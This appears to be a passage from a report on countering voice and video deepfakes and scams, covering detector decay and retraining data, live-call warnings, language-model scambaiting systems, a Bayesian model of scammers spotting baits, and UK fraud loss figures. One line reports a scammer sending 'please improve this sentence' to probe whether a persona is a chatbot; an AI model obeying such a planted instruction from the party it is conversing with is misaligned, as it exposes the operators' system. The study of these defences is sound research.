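Other tests of freely available detectors have had similar results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a competing product, reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors were right only 48–63% of the time, and that one of them called every clip fake. But the detector in the 2026 listening game did far better.

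Outdated training data explains part of the problem. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites a test in which the same design had an error rate of 49% when trained on a 2019 dataset and 28% when trained on SpoofCeleb. But newer data doesn't guarantee success. Sharma and Wang tested eight detectors, including two trained on ASVspoof 5 data. One of those two performed best of the eight, while the other did no better than guessing.

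### How often detectors need retraining

Video detectors can become outdated within months. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a collection of real and faked webcam videos first released in August 2024. It caught 98.7% of the fakes from that collection but only 64.2% of those from a version produced in April 2025. It also wrongly flagged more genuine videos, up from 2.7% to 4.2%. By a rough calculation, its ability to tell fakes from genuine videos (measured by d′) halved, from 4.2 to 2.1.

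The researchers attribute the decline to about six months of progress in making fakes. But about half of the newer fakes were animated from a single still picture, a method missing from the older collection, so the detector was tested on a new kind of fake as well as better versions of the old ones. Differences between the people and recordings probably mattered too, because a detector trained on the newer videos wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine older ones. Whatever the reason, someone using the first detector in 2025 would have missed over a third of the newer fakes, while a detector trained on the newer collection caught 99.2% of them.

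Retraining a good detector may not take much new material. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) started with a large detector with an error rate of 6.42% on a recent batch of speech generators. They trained it further on fakes from that batch, from the one before it, or from a much older one, along with an equal amount of real speech. The table shows its error rate on new clips from the recent batch.

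| Extra fakes | From the recent batch | From the batch before | From the oldest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.42% | 6.42% | 6.42% |
| 30 minutes | 6.35% | 6.37% | 6.38% |
| 2 hours | 5.36% | 5.64% | 6.39% |
| 4 hours | 2.23% | 3.22% | 5.92% |
| 8 hours | 0.57% | 1.52% | 3.99% |

Retraining the detector on eight hours of speech from the right generators removed over 90% of the errors. A developer can produce that much cheaply if the generator is for sale. Fakes from the previous batch worked nearly as well, perhaps because neighbouring generations use similar techniques. Even the oldest fakes helped a little. But the real speech used for retraining came from the same collection as the real speech in the test, so the detector may have improved partly by learning to recognize recordings from that collection.

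Knowing when to retrain a detector is difficult. Wang and colleagues propose a warning signal based on the detector's internal measurements of each clip. They calculate how far the distribution of these measurements shifts between older fakes and new ones. In one test, newer generators tended to produce a bigger shift even though the largest detector still made no mistakes, so the signal could appear before accuracy falls. But to calculate it, a company needs clips that it already knows are fake.

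*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) says that new generator designs appear every month, while retraining takes months or years. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), developers mostly retrain detectors by hand and at irregular intervals. Evidence from video suggests that retraining twice a year is too seldom, though no single schedule suits every detector. Developers would do better to collect samples whenever a popular generator comes out than to wait for a fixed date.

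### Warnings on the phone

Phone companies can check where a call comes from more easily than whether the voice is real. Caller authentication confirms that a call comes from the number on the screen. This helps against a scammer who fakes a bank's number, but not against one who calls from his own phone and imitates a grandson's voice.

Software that detects cloned voices has to work during the call. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are designed for complete recordings and that researchers have done little work on live audio. Many detectors were also trained on recordings of people calmly reading aloud, while a scammer posing as a grandson may sob or whisper. A warning just after the call could still stop a payment, unless the scammer kept the victim on the line until the money had gone.

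False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because cloned voices are so rare that most of the calls flagged by even an accurate detector would be genuine. A phone that warned users about suspicious requests, such as for gift cards or secrecy, would probably give fewer false warnings. It would also work against scammers who use their own voices, although it would have to analyse private conversations.

### Programs that talk to scammers

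Defenders can learn about new methods sooner by letting scammers approach them. In scambaiting, someone pretends to be a victim to waste a scammer's time or find out how the scam works. Language models can now generate most of the scambaiter's replies.

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, created 37 fictional people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, and a system using a language model chatted with 568 of those accounts. Conversations of at least ten turns lasted nearly eight days on average, and the longest ran to 487 messages. A person reviewed sensitive steps, such as sending a synthetic selfie. At the system's busiest, the language model cost only about $2 a day.

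In 63% of the conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app, usually within the first two dozen messages. Payment details typically came after about 70 messages. Social networks therefore see mostly small talk, which may be why scam filters flag so little. Some scammers brought up cryptocurrency scams, apparently to seem trustworthy. One sent a persona the message "please improve this sentence", which looks like an instruction meant for a chatbot.

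Almost all the scammers tried to be likeable, and only 7% used urgency or scarcity. The standard advice to beware of anyone who rushes you would not have helped people spot most of them, although the researchers deliberately left out scams that depend on urgency.

If researchers ran a system like this with the same personas every year, they could also count how many scammers approached the personas and measure how soon the scripts changed, which loss figures don't show. They still couldn't measure how often scams succeed, because the personas never pay.

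Other systems try to find the bank accounts where scammers collect money. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated one that wrote to 2,638 scammers' email addresses over five months. About 49% replied, and roughly 32% of those revealed an account or similar details, which is about 15% of all the addresses. Around half of the addresses that didn't reply were already inactive, so in many cases the defenders were too late. The operators passed what they learned to financial institutions. The disclosure rate doesn't measure how many accounts the banks closed, or how quickly the scammers replaced them.

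### What happens when scammers expect baits

Scammers will look for ways to recognize baits if there are enough of them. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled this contest. The scammer doesn't know whether he is talking to a real victim or a bait, but each reply gives him a weak hint. He starts with an estimate, p, of the chance that the other person is real, and updates it using Bayes' rule:

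new p = p × P(hint | victim) / [p × P(hint | victim) + (1 − p) × P(hint | bait)]

Suppose a scammer starts out 70% sure that he is talking to a real victim, then gets an answer that baits give twice as often as real victims do. His estimate falls to 54%. He then decides whether to go on, test the other person or give up. He gains 100 points for a payment, loses 5 for each turn with a bait and loses 20 for giving up. The defender gains 150 points for learning an account number.

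In the model, scamming stops being profitable when baits make up 55–60% of the people a scammer talks to. Defenders learn the most account numbers at a lower share, about 45%, because scammers who expect more baits than that abandon too many conversations. Until baits are very common, scammers still get money from about half of the real victims they reach.

For baits to make up 55–60% of a scammer's contacts, defenders would need more than one bait for every real person who answers, and probably far more in practice. At the model's starting point, the scammer gains about 53 points from an average conversation with a real victim and loses 32 on one with a bait. If neither figure changed, he would break even when 62% of his contacts were baits, close to the model's result. If automation cut his loss on each bait conversation by nine-tenths, he would break even at 94%.

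The "equal pace" figures from Satyam and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that the arms race favours defenders when both sides improve at the same pace. On scales from 0 to 1, scammers' ability to spot baits rises to 0.5, while the baits' realism rises to 0.75. The scales also measure different things, so even equal increases might not take equal effort. Scammers' earnings rose by about a quarter as both sides improved, so defenders learned more account numbers without making the scams less profitable.

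In the model's longer simulations, scammers always ran out of bank accounts before defenders ran out of email addresses. This follows from the set-up, which gave scammers 50 accounts and defenders 1,000 addresses, with no way for either side to get more. Real scammers recruit new account holders, which the model leaves out. How quickly baits could exhaust the supply of accounts depends on how fast scammers recruit.

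### Who has a reason to act

Detectors and baits help only if someone acts on what they find. Kaur and colleagues reported the scam sites they found to 71 companies that hosted them, and 27 did not reply during the study. After a week, 59% of the sites were still online.

British banks want technology and phone companies to share the cost of refunds. The loss figures suggest that phone companies deserve more attention than they get, because the many scams that start online tend to involve small losses. The averages below are for authorised push payment (APP) fraud and are calculated from UK Finance's rounded shares and totals for 2025.

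| Where the scam started | Share of cases | Share of losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 66% | 32% | about £1,100 |
| Phone or text | 17% | 28% | about £3,800 |
| Unknown | 11% | 24% | about £5,100 |

Scams that start by phone or text cost victims nearly as much in total as scams that start online, though there are only about a quarter as many cases. But the origin of 24% of the losses is unknown, so either group's total could be much larger than the other's.

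UK Finance wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to make high-risk platforms do more to prevent fraudulent advertising, where many investment scams begin. It also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and keep payments on their sites. It accuses technology companies of profiting from fraud. A platform that earns money from an advertisement has less reason to check it if the platform doesn't pay for the resulting losses.

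The EU rules described in the previous section make platforms pay only for content they had been told about. This should speed up the removal of reported scams but give platforms little reason to look for new ones. Under Australia's broader duty to prevent scams, a platform that waited for reports could be breaking the law.
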